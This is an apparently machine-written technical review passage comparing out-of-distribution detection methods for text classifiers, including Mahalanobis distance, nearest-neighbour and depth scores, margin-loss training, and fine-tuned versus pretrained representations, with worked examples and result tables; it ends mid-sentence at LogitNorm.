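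For Danish, the task was tagging names in news text, and the unfamiliar text was tweets. The ensemble raised the AUROC from 50% to 60%, while three versions of BERT each reached 86%. Switching to a pretrained model therefore helped far more than averaging, although the test had only 109 unfamiliar sentences. On Finnish part-of-speech tagging, the ensemble scored 67%, the single LSTM 63% and BERT with dropout 64%. Ulmer and colleagues reported the best-performing uncertainty score for each model. This slightly favours models that produce several predictions, because they have more scores to choose from. They did not include an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, so the tests do not isolate the effect of adding dropout to it.

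No score was always best. One score, K / [K + Σ exp(z_k)], rises and falls with energy, so it ranks a single network's outputs in the same order as energy does. It had no consistent advantage over softmax confidence. The runs disagreed little on the sentences examined closely. Most of the uncertainty was already present within each run, which limits what averaging the runs can add. Li and colleagues' argument that disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulates is consistent with this.

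More training data helped the pretrained models separate familiar from unfamiliar text, especially in Danish. But on the unfamiliar Danish text, their uncertainty became less predictive of large errors, and the models with the least training data did best by that measure. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that longer fine-tuning may make a model lose features that would otherwise have raised its uncertainty.

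## Scoring by distance from the training data

The final layer of a classifier discards most of the information in the representation. With three labels, the softmax probabilities depend only on two differences between logits, so a representation of 768 numbers can change in at least 766 independent directions without changing the probabilities. With 150 labels, at least 619 such directions remain. Energy also depends on the overall level of the logits, but this makes it sensitive to only one more direction. If an unfamiliar text differs from the training data only in directions that the final layer ignores, no score computed from the logits can detect it.

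Distance-based scores compare a text's whole representation with those of the training texts, so they can detect these differences. They don't require retraining the model, only the training texts or statistics computed from them. They can also detect extrapolation, but not unfamiliar texts whose representations overlap with those of familiar texts.

### Mahalanobis distance

The best-known score of this type is the Mahalanobis distance, which Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace to a 2018 paper on image classifiers by Lee and colleagues. The calculation has four steps:

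1. Run the fine-tuned classifier on every training text and save the representation h that enters the final layer.
2. For each label k, average the representations of its training texts to get the class centre μ_k.
3. Subtract from each representation the centre of its own class, and use these differences to estimate a single covariance matrix for all classes: S = (1/N) Σ_i (h_i − μ_{y_i})(h_i − μ_{y_i})ᵀ, where y_i is the label of text i and N is the number of training texts.
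4. For a new text, compute the squared distance to every class centre and keep the smallest: score = min_k (h − μ_k)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_k).

The matrix S describes how much the representations vary around their class centres in each direction. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which familiar texts vary little. Some papers, including Müller and Hein's, put a minus sign in front of the formula, so low values indicate unfamiliar text.

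#### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a classifier that separates *balance* requests from *transfer* requests represents each request as two numbers, h₁ and h₂. The class centres are (2, 0) for *balance* and (−2, 0) for *transfer*. Around each centre, h₁ has variance 1, h₂ has variance 0.25, and the two vary independently. The logits are h₁ for *balance* and −h₁ for *transfer*, so the final layer does not use h₂. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the *balance* centre is (h₁ − 2)² + h₂²/0.25.

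| Request | Representation | Softmax confidence | Squared ordinary distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical *balance* request | (3, 0.5) | 0.998 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Could be either | (0, 0) | 0.500 | 4 | 4 |
| Far beyond the *balance* centre | (5, 0) | 0.99995 | 9 | 9 |
| Unusual in the ignored direction | (2, 3) | 0.982 | 9 | 36 |

If the familiar representations follow bell curves, a softmax threshold that accepts 95% of them is a confidence of about 0.70. The equivalent Mahalanobis threshold is a squared distance between 5 and 6. The softmax threshold flags only the request that could belong to either class, which is ambiguous but not especially unusual. The Mahalanobis threshold accepts that request and flags the last two, even though the classifier is at least 98% confident about both.

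The last two requests are equally far from the *balance* centre in ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances differ because an h₂ value of 3 is six standard deviations from the centre, while an h₁ value of 5 is only three.

### Nearest neighbours and cosine similarity

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a text's representation to the k-th closest training representation. Zhou, Liu and Chen tested a version, described below, that uses cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two representations. Its score is the negative of the highest cosine between the new text and any stored familiar text. The table shows what each score requires for a BERT classifier with 150 intents and 15,000 training queries.

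| Score | Assumption | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Each class follows a normal distribution, and all classes have the same covariance | About 0.7 million (150 centres and one matrix) |
| Nearest neighbour | Familiar texts have close neighbours in the training set | About 11.5 million |
| Cosine | Direction separates familiar from unfamiliar text, and length does not matter | About 11.5 million, or 0.1 million if it uses only class centres |

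Mahalanobis scoring needs no more storage as the training set grows, but S can be hard to estimate. With N texts and K classes, S has no inverse if N − K is smaller than the length of the representation. Nearest-neighbour scoring avoids this problem and also works when a class has an irregular shape or forms several clusters. However, it has to compare each new text with stored examples, which *ReMaD* (2026) notes can require a lot of computation for large datasets. In the benchmark by Baran and colleagues, nearest neighbours beat softmax confidence in every test.

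If every representation has a length of 1, ranking texts by their highest cosine is the same as ranking them by distance to the single nearest neighbour, because the squared distance between two representations is then 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Cosine ignores length, which can be a disadvantage. In the two-dimensional example, (5, 0) points in the same direction as the *balance* centre, so a cosine score based on class centres would rate it as perfectly familiar.

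Mahalanobis distance can also work poorly when representation vectors vary widely in length. Müller and Hein found that in some image classifiers these lengths vary much more than the method's assumption of a normal distribution allows. Dividing each vector by its length improved detection, but their evidence comes from images, so it does not show whether text classifiers need the same correction.

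### Requests outside an assistant's intents

Mahalanobis distance detected out-of-scope requests better than softmax confidence on all the intent datasets in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, by Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021). They fine-tuned RoBERTa on familiar requests only and averaged each result over ten runs. The datasets included CLINC, ROSTD and SNIPS. The unfamiliar requests in ROSTD are mostly subjective, vague or emotional remarks. For SNIPS, the researchers left some of the seven intents out of training and used those as the unfamiliar requests.

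| Dataset | Softmax AUROC (%) | Mahalanobis AUROC (%) | Softmax FPR95 (%) | Mahalanobis FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC | 97.1 | 98.4 | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| ROSTD | 99.3 | 99.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| SNIPS | 95.3 | 97.6 | 18.2 | 11.2 |

The CLINC test set has 1,000 out-of-scope requests, and the detector would wrongly accept about 73 of them instead of 125. The improvement on SNIPS is less certain because FPR95 varied by about 10 points between runs, depending partly on which intents were missing.

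Distance helps only if the model's representations separate familiar requests from unfamiliar ones, so the choice of model mattered as much as the choice of score. BERT with Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 97.3% and an FPR95 of 12.5% on CLINC, almost the same as RoBERTa with softmax confidence. With a small convolutional network, Mahalanobis distance was worse than softmax confidence on SNIPS (AUROC of 87.1% versus 93.7%).

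#### Where the extra information comes from

Podolskiy and colleagues explained the improvement by splitting the distance into separate directions. For a given class centre, the squared Mahalanobis distance equals

Σ_i a_i² / λ_i,

where a_i is how far the representation lies from the centre along direction i, and λ_i is the variance of familiar requests around their centres in that direction. The directions are the principal components, ordered from the largest variance to the smallest. A departure of 1 adds 0.25 to the total where the variance is 4, but 100 where the variance is 0.01.

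In the fine-tuned RoBERTa, the 150 class centres were almost at right angles to one another and almost equally far from the origin. Requests stayed close to their centres, with an average cosine of 0.96, so familiar requests took up only about 150 dimensions, one per intent. Out-of-scope requests stood out in the components after the 150th, where familiar requests hardly varied. This pattern did not appear in RoBERTa before fine-tuning or in the convolutional network. Euclidean distance, which gives all directions equal weight, was much worse at detecting out-of-scope requests.

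Neural collapse may explain why softmax misses this signal. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes it as a tendency, late in training, for the representations of each class to gather around the class's centre and for the final-layer weights to line up with those centres. If this happens in an intent classifier, the components after the 150th have little effect on the final layer's output.

Requests close to a known intent still caused errors. CLINC has an intent for sending text messages, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message". Some of the worst apparent errors were labelling mistakes, such as a request for today's weather forecast labelled out of scope.

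### Using more than the last layer

Earlier layers may contain information that the last one has lost. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) tested this without class labels. For each of the 12 layers in BERT or RoBERTa, they computed one centre and one covariance matrix, then measured each text's Mahalanobis distance from the centre. They combined the 12 distances with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around familiar data and here amounts to choosing a weight for each layer.

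The best layer varied by dataset. BERT's top layer worked best for distinguishing film reviews from text from other tasks. For CLINC, the best layer was near the bottom or in the middle, depending on how the researchers summarised each layer.

| Method on CLINC, without intent labels | BERT AUROC (%) | RoBERTa AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer, raw representation | 64.6 | 59.9 |
| All layers, Euclidean distances | 55.3 | 56.9 |
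| All layers, Mahalanobis distances | 76.7 | 78.6 |
| All layers, Mahalanobis distances, extra fine-tuning | 82.1 | 84.4 |

Combining layers helped only when the distance accounted for covariance; the Euclidean version did worse than the best single layer. The extra fine-tuning trained the model to predict hidden words in the familiar requests and to distinguish those requests from sentences in books and Wikipedia. The best result was still 14 points below the 98.4% that Podolskiy and colleagues reached with a single layer of a model fine-tuned on intent labels, so the method is most useful when labels are unavailable.

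#### Replacing Mahalanobis distance with depth

Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, also used every layer, but with a fine-tuned classifier and a different score. They average a text's representations across the layers, then measure how central the result is among the training texts with the same predicted label. The measure, called integrated rank-weighted depth, works as follows:

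1. Choose a random direction and project the new representation and the training representations onto it.
2. Find the share of training points on each side of the new point, and keep the smaller share.
3. Repeat for many directions and average the results.

A point near the middle has close to half of the training data on each side, so its depth approaches 0.5. A point outside the data in most directions has a depth close to zero. The OOD score is the negative of the depth. The method does not assume that classes follow normal distributions and does not need to invert a covariance matrix.

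They tested three pretrained models on four familiar datasets and eight unfamiliar ones, with several training runs and stopping points. Over 1,440 combinations, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 89.7% and energy had 89.9%. The distance and depth scores gave these averages:

| Score | Last layer, AUROC (%) | Average of all layers, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 93.8 | 81.2 |
| Depth | 92.6 | 97.0 |

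When both methods used only the last layer, depth did slightly worse than Mahalanobis distance, so its advantage depends on averaging the layers. The same averaging made Mahalanobis distance worse than softmax confidence. Colombo and colleagues suggest that averaged representations may not fit the normal distribution that Mahalanobis distance assumes. Mahalanobis distance also did better on TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they seek, where it averaged 99.0% and depth averaged 97.6%.

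### Training classes to form compact clusters

Some of the highest detection results for text come from changing the representations as well as the score. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), TREC questions and newsgroup posts. For each one, the out-of-distribution texts came from datasets for other tasks. The table gives averages over these four datasets, with and without an extra training loss that pulls representations of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

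| Score | Ordinary training, AUROC (%) | Ordinary training, FPR95 (%) | With margin loss, AUROC (%) | With margin loss, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 94.1 | 35.0 | 93.0 | 33.7 |
| Energy | 94.0 | 34.7 | 93.9 | 31.0 |
| Cosine | 98.2 | 9.7 | 99.0 | 3.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.5 | 7.3 | 99.5 | 1.7 |

Switching from softmax confidence to Mahalanobis distance reduced FPR95 from 35.0% to 7.3% without retraining, and adding the margin loss reduced it to 1.7%. Cosine similarity was nearly as good as Mahalanobis distance. The biggest improvement was on SST-2, where FPR95 fell from 61.3% with softmax confidence to 18.3% with Mahalanobis distance and 0.6% with the margin loss added.

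Colombo and colleagues, who used the same collection of datasets, found a much smaller advantage for Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa, with an average AUROC of 91.7% compared with 91.4% for softmax confidence. Training time may explain part of the discrepancy, because their average includes models from early in fine-tuning. Longer training made detection worse for every combination of model and score except Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa. After 10,000 steps, Mahalanobis distance outperformed their own depth score on that model.

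#### How the margin loss works

Each training step uses a batch of M labelled texts with representations h_1 to h_M, each of d numbers. The loss has two parts. The first penalises distance between texts with the same label:

L_pos = Σ_i (1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p in P(i)} ‖h_i − h_p‖²,

where P(i) is the set of other texts in the batch with the same label as text i. The second penalises texts with different labels if they are too close:

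L_neg = Σ_i (1/|N(i)|) Σ_{n in N(i)} max(0, ξ − ‖h_i − h_n‖²),

where N(i) is the set of texts with other labels and ξ is the margin. Zhou and colleagues set ξ to the largest squared distance between any two texts with the same label in the batch. A pair with different labels therefore adds nothing to the loss once it is at least as far apart as the most distant pair with the same label.

Suppose the representations are single numbers, with two *balance* requests at 0 and 2 and two *transfer* requests at 3 and 4. The squared distances within the classes are 4 and 1, so the margin is 4. Of the four pairs with different labels, only the requests at 2 and 3 have a squared distance below the margin. Their squared distance is 1, which is 3 too small, so training pushes them apart. It also pulls the two *balance* requests toward each other, and does the same for the two *transfer* requests.

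In this batch, L_pos is 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. The shortfall of 3 counts once for the request at 2 and once for the request at 3. The formula averages it over two pairs each time, so L_neg is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. The margin loss is (L_pos + L_neg)/dM = 13/4 = 3.25. Zhou and colleagues add twice this loss to the ordinary cross-entropy loss, so the model still learns to classify.

The method uses other known classes in place of unfamiliar text during training, so it needs no real unfamiliar text. Accuracy on the four familiar datasets changed by at most 0.3 points, and the largest change was an improvement. The method also worked on smaller models. With BERT Base, it reduced the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 21.5% to 8.1%.

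A more common contrastive loss, which raises the cosine similarity of texts with the same label relative to other pairs, did not help. With Mahalanobis distance, it increased average FPR95 from 7.3% to 10.5%. Zhou and colleagues argue that this loss has little further effect once the classes are moderately well separated.

#### Easy differences between tasks

Surface differences between datasets, such as length, may account for some of these near-perfect results. Zhou and colleagues did not match their datasets by length. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, a later study of language-model representations by Saghir (2026), one score separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 91.9%, but only 53.0% when the messages were of similar length. A Mahalanobis-type distance did no worse on the same task when length was matched, so the effect depends on the score.

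### New classes from the same dataset

Zhou and colleagues also ran a harder test that is closer to what happens when users ask for something new. They removed one randomly chosen class from TREC or the newsgroup posts, trained the model on the other classes, and used the removed class as the unfamiliar text. They repeated this five times for each dataset.

| Method | TREC AUROC (%) | TREC FPR95 (%) | Newsgroups AUROC (%) | Newsgroups FPR95 (%) |
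|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 73.7 | 56.5 | 76.4 | 80.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 75.5 | 56.1 | 77.2 | 74.1 |
| Margin loss and softmax confidence | 64.1 | 66.4 | 74.6 | 82.0 |
| Margin loss and Mahalanobis | 76.6 | 61.3 | 78.5 | 72.7 |

No method reached an AUROC of 80%. Mahalanobis distance beat softmax confidence by only 1.8 points on TREC and 0.8 on newsgroups, compared with 4.4 points when the unfamiliar text came from other tasks. Adding the margin loss raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by about one point on each dataset, but it worsened FPR95 by five points on TREC. On newsgroups, the threshold for the best method would still accept nearly three-quarters of the posts from the missing class.

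Missing classes are sometimes easier to detect. On SNIPS, which also used missing classes from the same dataset, Podolskiy and colleagues reached 97.6%. Their results fell sharply when the split separated two closely related intents, such as searching for a film screening and searching for a creative work. The similarity between the new class and the known ones can therefore matter more than the choice of score.

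### Does making classes more compact help?

A recent result on images seems to contradict the case for compact classes. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) reports that adding CenterLoss, which pulls representations towards their class centres, lowered the average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. Ray suggests that very tight classes may squeeze the space between clusters and make the covariance matrix harder to invert reliably.

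The experiment is weak evidence against using the margin loss for text. Ray trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers, other photographs and random noise. Ray compared the versions using only one random seed each. When Ray repeated the CenterLoss version with five seeds, its average AUROC ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, a spread about twice the claimed difference. The final score also came from a small network trained on house numbers and noise as examples of unfamiliar images, so the experiment did not isolate the effect on Mahalanobis distance.

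The training losses differ too. CenterLoss only pulls representations together, while the margin loss also separates classes that are too close. Zhou and colleagues' results are more relevant to text classifiers and come from five runs per dataset, but they show a clear benefit only when the unfamiliar text comes from another task.

The spread of the unfamiliar texts also matters, and training on familiar data does not directly control it. A group's average squared Mahalanobis distance from a fixed centre is the squared distance from that centre to the group's mean, plus a term for the group's spread around its mean. With representations of 768 numbers and an invertible S, training texts have an average squared distance of exactly 768 from their own class centres. Suppose a group of unfamiliar texts has its mean at a squared distance of 100 from a class centre and half the variance of familiar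 texts in every direction. Its average squared distance from that centre is 100 + 384 = 484, so these texts score as more familiar than the training data.

Saghir found this pattern in a language model that had not been fine-tuned for the task. When ordinary tweets were treated as familiar and hateful ones as unfamiliar, a distance score had an AUROC of 44.4%, worse than guessing. A simple classifier trained with labels reached 64.4% on the same features, so they contained useful information. The hateful tweets were centred farther from the reference point but were more tightly clustered. Distance did better than chance in five of ten other evaluations, and the other five were inconclusive.

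## Choosing between fine-tuned and original representations

A distance score can use the representations of the fine-tuned classifier or those of the pretrained model it started from. The classifier already produces the fine-tuned representations, so they need no extra computation, while the original ones require running a second model on every text. The original representations are usually better at detecting text from a different source, and the fine-tuned ones are usually better at detecting new classes from a familiar source.

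### RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) measured Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances in RoBERTa-base before and after fine-tuning. Even before fine-tuning, they used the labelled training texts to compute the class centres and covariance matrix.

They fine-tuned the model for ten epochs (passes through the training data) in three ways. The first used cross-entropy loss alone. The second, task-adaptive pretraining, trained the model to predict hidden words in the familiar texts before switching to cross-entropy. The third combined cross-entropy with a contrastive loss, which pulls texts with the same label together. The table gives the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance as a percentage.

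| Familiar → unfamiliar | Original | Cross-entropy | Task-adaptive | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups → SST-2 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| Newsgroups → MNLI | 0.0 | 16.6 | 17.5 | 15.6 |
| Newsgroups → RTE | 0.0 | 28.5 | 35.2 | 24.8 |
| Newsgroups → IMDB | 1.2 | 20.6 | 15.9 | 15.0 |
| Newsgroups → Multi30K | 0.0 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 20.1 |
| Newsgroups → HuffPost news | 0.0 | 23.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 |
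| Newsgroups → CLINC, out of scope | 0.0 | 18.9 | 21.3 | 23.0 |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 0.4 | 61.8 | 68.3 | 80.0 |
| HuffPost news → its other classes | 93.9 | 47.9 | 50.2 | 46.7 |

The original model outperformed every fine-tuned model by a wide margin in all eight tests with text from another dataset. Fine-tuning did better when the unfamiliar text came from new classes of the same news source. The original model's AUROC was then 55.0%, little better than guessing, while fine-tuning with cross-entropy raised it to 87.7% in the main results and 88.7% in the epoch-by-epoch results. The second figure is probably correct, because the main results list identical numbers for cross-entropy and the contrastive loss on this test. The table above therefore uses the epoch-by-epoch FPR95 for cross-entropy.

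Part of the original model's failure on new classes comes from the Mahalanobis score. A nearest-neighbour score reached an AUROC of 81.6% with the same representations, although its FPR95 was still 84.5%. Most of these results come from a single training run, but repeating two of the newsgroup pairs three times gave the same averages.

### Why fine-tuning has opposite effects

Pretraining groups texts by domain, meaning their general topic, style and source. In RoBERTa before fine-tuning, the centres of two newsgroups were on average only 1.5 degrees apart, while posts lay about 4.3 degrees from their own group's centre. The newsgroups therefore overlapped almost completely, but together they formed a compact cluster far from film reviews or image captions. A distance score can easily detect text outside such a cluster, but not a new class from the same source, which falls inside it.

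Fine-tuning splits the cluster by label. After one epoch of cross-entropy training, the newsgroup centres were about 91 degrees apart. Before fine-tuning, unfamiliar articles in the news test were on average only 0.14 degrees farther from the nearest class centre than familiar ones. After one epoch, they were about 12 degrees farther. However, text from another dataset tends to end up between the new clusters, where it is harder to separate from familiar text.

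Fine-tuning harms Mahalanobis distance only if it shrinks the difference between domains relative to the variation among familiar texts. If it halved every difference along some direction, the standard deviation of familiar texts would halve too, and the distance would stay the same. Suppose the familiar texts are film reviews with a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and restaurant reviews lie 10 away from their mean, which adds 100 to the squared distance. If fine-tuning reduces the gap to 1 but the standard deviation only to 0.5, the same direction adds 4.

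#### Evidence that general features disappear

Chen and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning removes information unrelated to the label. They saved copies of RoBERTa while it learned to classify SST-2 film reviews, then trained small classifiers on each copy's representations to predict sentence length and whether two neighbouring words were in the wrong order. As fine-tuning continued, sentiment accuracy tended to rise, but both properties became harder to predict, and the model became worse at detecting IMDB reviews as out-of-distribution.

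These trends could coincide without one causing the other, so they also tried to preserve the original features during fine-tuning. The most effective method trained the classification layer alone before training the whole network. Across four background shifts, it reduced the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 81.0% to 60.3%. This supports their explanation, but the original model still did much better, at 29.9%. The method also raised FPR95 on semantic shifts from 33.9% to 41.6%.

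Losing these features may do little harm if the only aim is correct labels, since classifiers often stay accurate on text from a new source. But it is a disadvantage when the system should flag the change of source.

### Stopping fine-tuning early

Fine-tuning erodes general features gradually, so stopping early can preserve some of them. The table shows how cross-entropy training affected accuracy and the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance in Uppaal and colleagues' tests.

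| Familiar → unfamiliar | Accuracy after 1, 4 and 10 epochs (%) | FPR95 after 1, 4 and 10 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups → RTE | 79.1, 85.1, 85.8 | 22.1, 23.8, 28.5 |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 93.8, 93.8, 93.9 | 25.4, 49.0, 61.8 |
| HuffPost news → its other classes | 74.5, 86.0, 89.0 | 62.6, 52.0, 47.9 |

Early stopping helped most on IMDB, where nine more epochs added 0.1 points of accuracy but more than doubled FPR95. On newsgroups, stopping after four epochs lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and modestly improved detection. On the news classes, stopping early made both accuracy and detection worse.

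Stopping fine-tuning when accuracy on familiar text levels off would have worked reasonably well on all three pairs. Accuracy levels off after about one epoch on IMDB, four on newsgroups and nine on the news classes. This rule needs no unfamiliar text, but it was chosen after seeing the results of a single run on each pair, so it needs testing on other data. Colombo and colleagues found that longer training did not make Mahalanobis distance a worse detector on RoBERTa, so the decline may depend on the datasets and training settings.

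Between the first and tenth epochs, the AUROC of softmax confidence on newsgroups and RTE rose from 75.7% to 83.3%, while that of Mahalanobis distance fell from 96.1% to 94.5%. Mahalanobis distance was still better at every epoch, but someone monitoring only softmax confidence would have concluded that longer training improves detection.

Training only a final layer on a fixed network fully preserves the original representations, but with RoBERTa, accuracy was too low. On newsgroups, it reached about 61% after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning.

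Detection also depends on which layer the representations come from. RoBERTa's classification head has an extra layer before the one that produces the logits. Taking representations after that extra layer instead of before it raised FPR95 on newsgroups and RTE from 28.5% to 37.3%.

### Combining the two representations

Chen and colleagues compared twelve existing methods on four background shifts and four semantic shifts. None did well on both kinds of shift. The table gives average FPR95, in per cent, for six of them.

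| Score | Representation | Background shifts | Semantic shifts | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Fine-tuned | 88.9 | 56.9 | 72.9 |
| Mahalanobis | Original | 29.9 | 70.7 | 50.3 |
| Mahalanobis | Fine-tuned | 81.0 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | Original | 28.7 | 63.9 | 46.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | Fine-tuned | 81.0 | 32.8 | 56.9 |
| Mahalanobis | Fine-tuned with margin loss | 51.7 | 37.6 | 44.6 |

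Choosing the representation mattered far more than choosing between the two distance scores. The margin loss, which also separates the known classes, was the best compromise among existing methods, but it still accepted about half of the text from new sources.

#### How GNOME works

People running a classifier rarely know which kind of shift to expect, so Chen and colleagues combined both representations in a score called GNOME. It takes four steps:

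1. Compute the text's Mahalanobis distance in the original model, d_o, and in the fine-tuned model, d_f.
2. Compute both distances for a set of familiar validation texts, and record their means, μ_o and μ_f, and their standard deviations, σ_o and σ_f.
3. Subtract the mean from each of the new text's distances and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Average the two results: GNOME = ½ [(d_o − μ_o)/σ_o + (d_f − μ_f)/σ_f].

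Suppose familiar texts have a mean distance of 800 and a standard deviation of 50 in the original model, and a mean of 900 and a standard deviation of 200 in the fine-tuned one.

| Text | d_o | d_f | Standardised distances | GNOME | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 800 | 1,100 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 950 |
| New source | 1,000 | 900 | 4 and 0 | 2 | 950 |
| New class | 800 | 1,700 | 0 and 4 | 2 | 1,250 |

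The fine-tuned model's distances vary more than the original model's, so they dominate a plain average. Standardising the distances before averaging gives both models equal influence, which helps detect text from a new source. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, skipping this step raised FPR95 on background shifts from 36.9% to 44.0% but lowered it on semantic shifts from 36.1% to 33.3%.

Averaging also weakens a signal that appears in only one model. If the two standardised distances vary independently among familiar texts, their average has a standard deviation of 0.71. A text 4 standard deviations from the mean in one model and at the mean in the other is then 2.8 standard deviations from the mean on the combined score. This may explain why GNOME was slightly worse than the better representation for each kind of shift, even though its overall FPR95 of 36.5% was the lowest.

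#### Gains on mixed shifts

GNOME also helped when the text differed in both source and task. With SST-2 as the familiar data, it reduced average FPR95 to 26.0%, compared with 35.8% for Mahalanobis distance in the original model, 48.8% in the fine-tuned one and 70.0% for softmax confidence. With newsgroups as the familiar data, the original model alone had an FPR95 of 0.01%, which left no room for improvement.

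The original model contributes information that the fine-tuned ones have lost, so the improvement does not come merely from running two models. Summing the Mahalanobis scores of five fine-tuned classifiers lowered average FPR95 on the eight single-shift tests only from 57.4% to 55.4%.

The original model alone may provide much of the benefit. Averaging its word representations over the first and last layers, instead of using the vector for the first position, reduced its FPR95 across the eight tests from 50.3% to 41.8%. With the same change, GNOME had an FPR95 of 35.9%. *DROID* (2025) also uses two encoders to detect out-of-scope requests, but adapts one to unlabelled text from the assistant's domain.

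### How difficult were the "near perfect" tests?

Uppaal and colleagues describe pretrained models as near perfect at detecting text from other domains, but many of their dataset pairs are easy to separate by length. Newsgroup posts average 289 tokens, while RTE examples average 48, SST-2 excerpts 19 and out-of-scope CLINC requests 9. IMDB reviews, the closest in length at 230 tokens, were the only texts in the seven newsgroup tests with an FPR95 above zero.

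Results in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) suggest that text length alone could produce much of this success. One score in the paper was a text's total probability under a language model, which depends heavily on length. With newsgroups as the familiar data, this score, computed with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, had an AUROC of 0.8% on SST-2 and 6.3% on RTE because it rated the short texts as more familiar. Reversing the score would give 99.2% and 93.7%, close to what the more sophisticated methods achieve.

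Length cannot fully explain the excellent FPR95 of 1.2% on IMDB, since total probability reached an AUROC of only 75.5% there. Zhang and colleagues combined the two models in another way, dividing the original model's probability for a text by the fine-tuned model's, and got almost perfect separation on the same pair of datasets. Both probabilities fall with length, so the division cancels much of its effect. Film reviews and newsgroup posts also differ greatly in topic, which may make them easier to separate.

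The original model did much worse on less obvious differences. In Chen and colleagues' toxicity tests, Mahalanobis distance in the original RoBERTa had an FPR95 of 44.4% when tweets were in-distribution and Wikipedia comments were out-of-distribution, and 73.7% when the two were swapped. Average FPR95 across the four background shifts also varied widely with the pretrained model, from 29.9% for RoBERTa-base to 58.7% for RoBERTa-large and 60.6% for BERT. Detection is therefore "near perfect" only for certain combinations of model and dataset.

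### Does the trade-off persist in larger models?

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, found the same strengths and weaknesses in LLaMA language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, every model detected text from other datasets with an AUROC of at least 99%. For the harder test, they split CLINC's banking intents and travel intents each into familiar and unfamiliar halves.

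| Model | Banking AUROC (%) | Banking FPR95 (%) | Travel AUROC (%) | Travel FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, original | 89.6 | 56.8 | 89.5 | 68.0 |
| LLaMA-65B, original | 95.1 | 25.5 | 95.9 | 18.2 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 95.8 | 23.1 | 98.0 | 4.5 |

Using Mahalanobis distance, the fine-tuned 7B model detected new intents slightly better than an original model about nine times its size, so fine-tuning was still valuable for this task.

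Liu, Zhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning LLaMA to write the name of the label did not noticeably harm the detection of text from other datasets. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to each layer. With newsgroups as the familiar data, AUROC was 99.7% before fine-tuning and 99.5% afterwards. When they added a classification layer instead, using SST-2, distance-based detection deteriorated during training. The way the model learns to give its answer may therefore matter as much as its size, but they compared the two approaches on only one familiar dataset.

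More recent models narrow the gap without fine-tuning. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) compared BERT with three sizes of Qwen3, a newer family of language models. They averaged each text's word representations and measured the average's Mahalanobis distance from a single centre, so they needed no labels.

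| Original model | CLINC AUROC (%) | SST AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.6 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 86.7 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 90.3 | 95.1 |

The newer models were much better at detecting out-of-scope requests, but not at separating film reviews from other datasets, where BERT already did well. Barkley and colleagues also tested a more complex detector, a small diffusion model trained on the representations. It was 17.5 points worse than Mahalanobis distance on SST with the smallest Qwen3, but the two detectors were nearly equal with the largest.

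For text, the evidence does not support their conclusion that unmodified models can rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. The best fine-tuned method in their CLINC comparison scored 82.1%, but it did not use intent labels. Podolskiy and colleagues reached 98.4% after fine-tuning RoBERTa on those labels, eight points above the largest Qwen3 tested. An assistant with labelled intents would therefore perform substantially worse using only the original representations.

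## Changing the training loss or output layer

Several methods retrain a classifier on only in-distribution examples so that its confidence better identifies out-of-distribution inputs. The strongest text results come from SNGP, which replaces the output layer with one that accounts for distance from the training data. On out-of-scope requests, it raised AUROC from 89.7% to 96.9% without lowering accuracy, although ordinary BERT with a Mahalanobis score has done about as well. Changing the loss has had more mixed results. LogitNorm works well on many image tests. SELFOOD often detects out-of-distribution text well but leaves the model unable to classify.

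### LogitNorm

Wei and colleagues remove cross-entropy's incentive to enlarge the logits by dividing the logits z by their norm before computing the loss:

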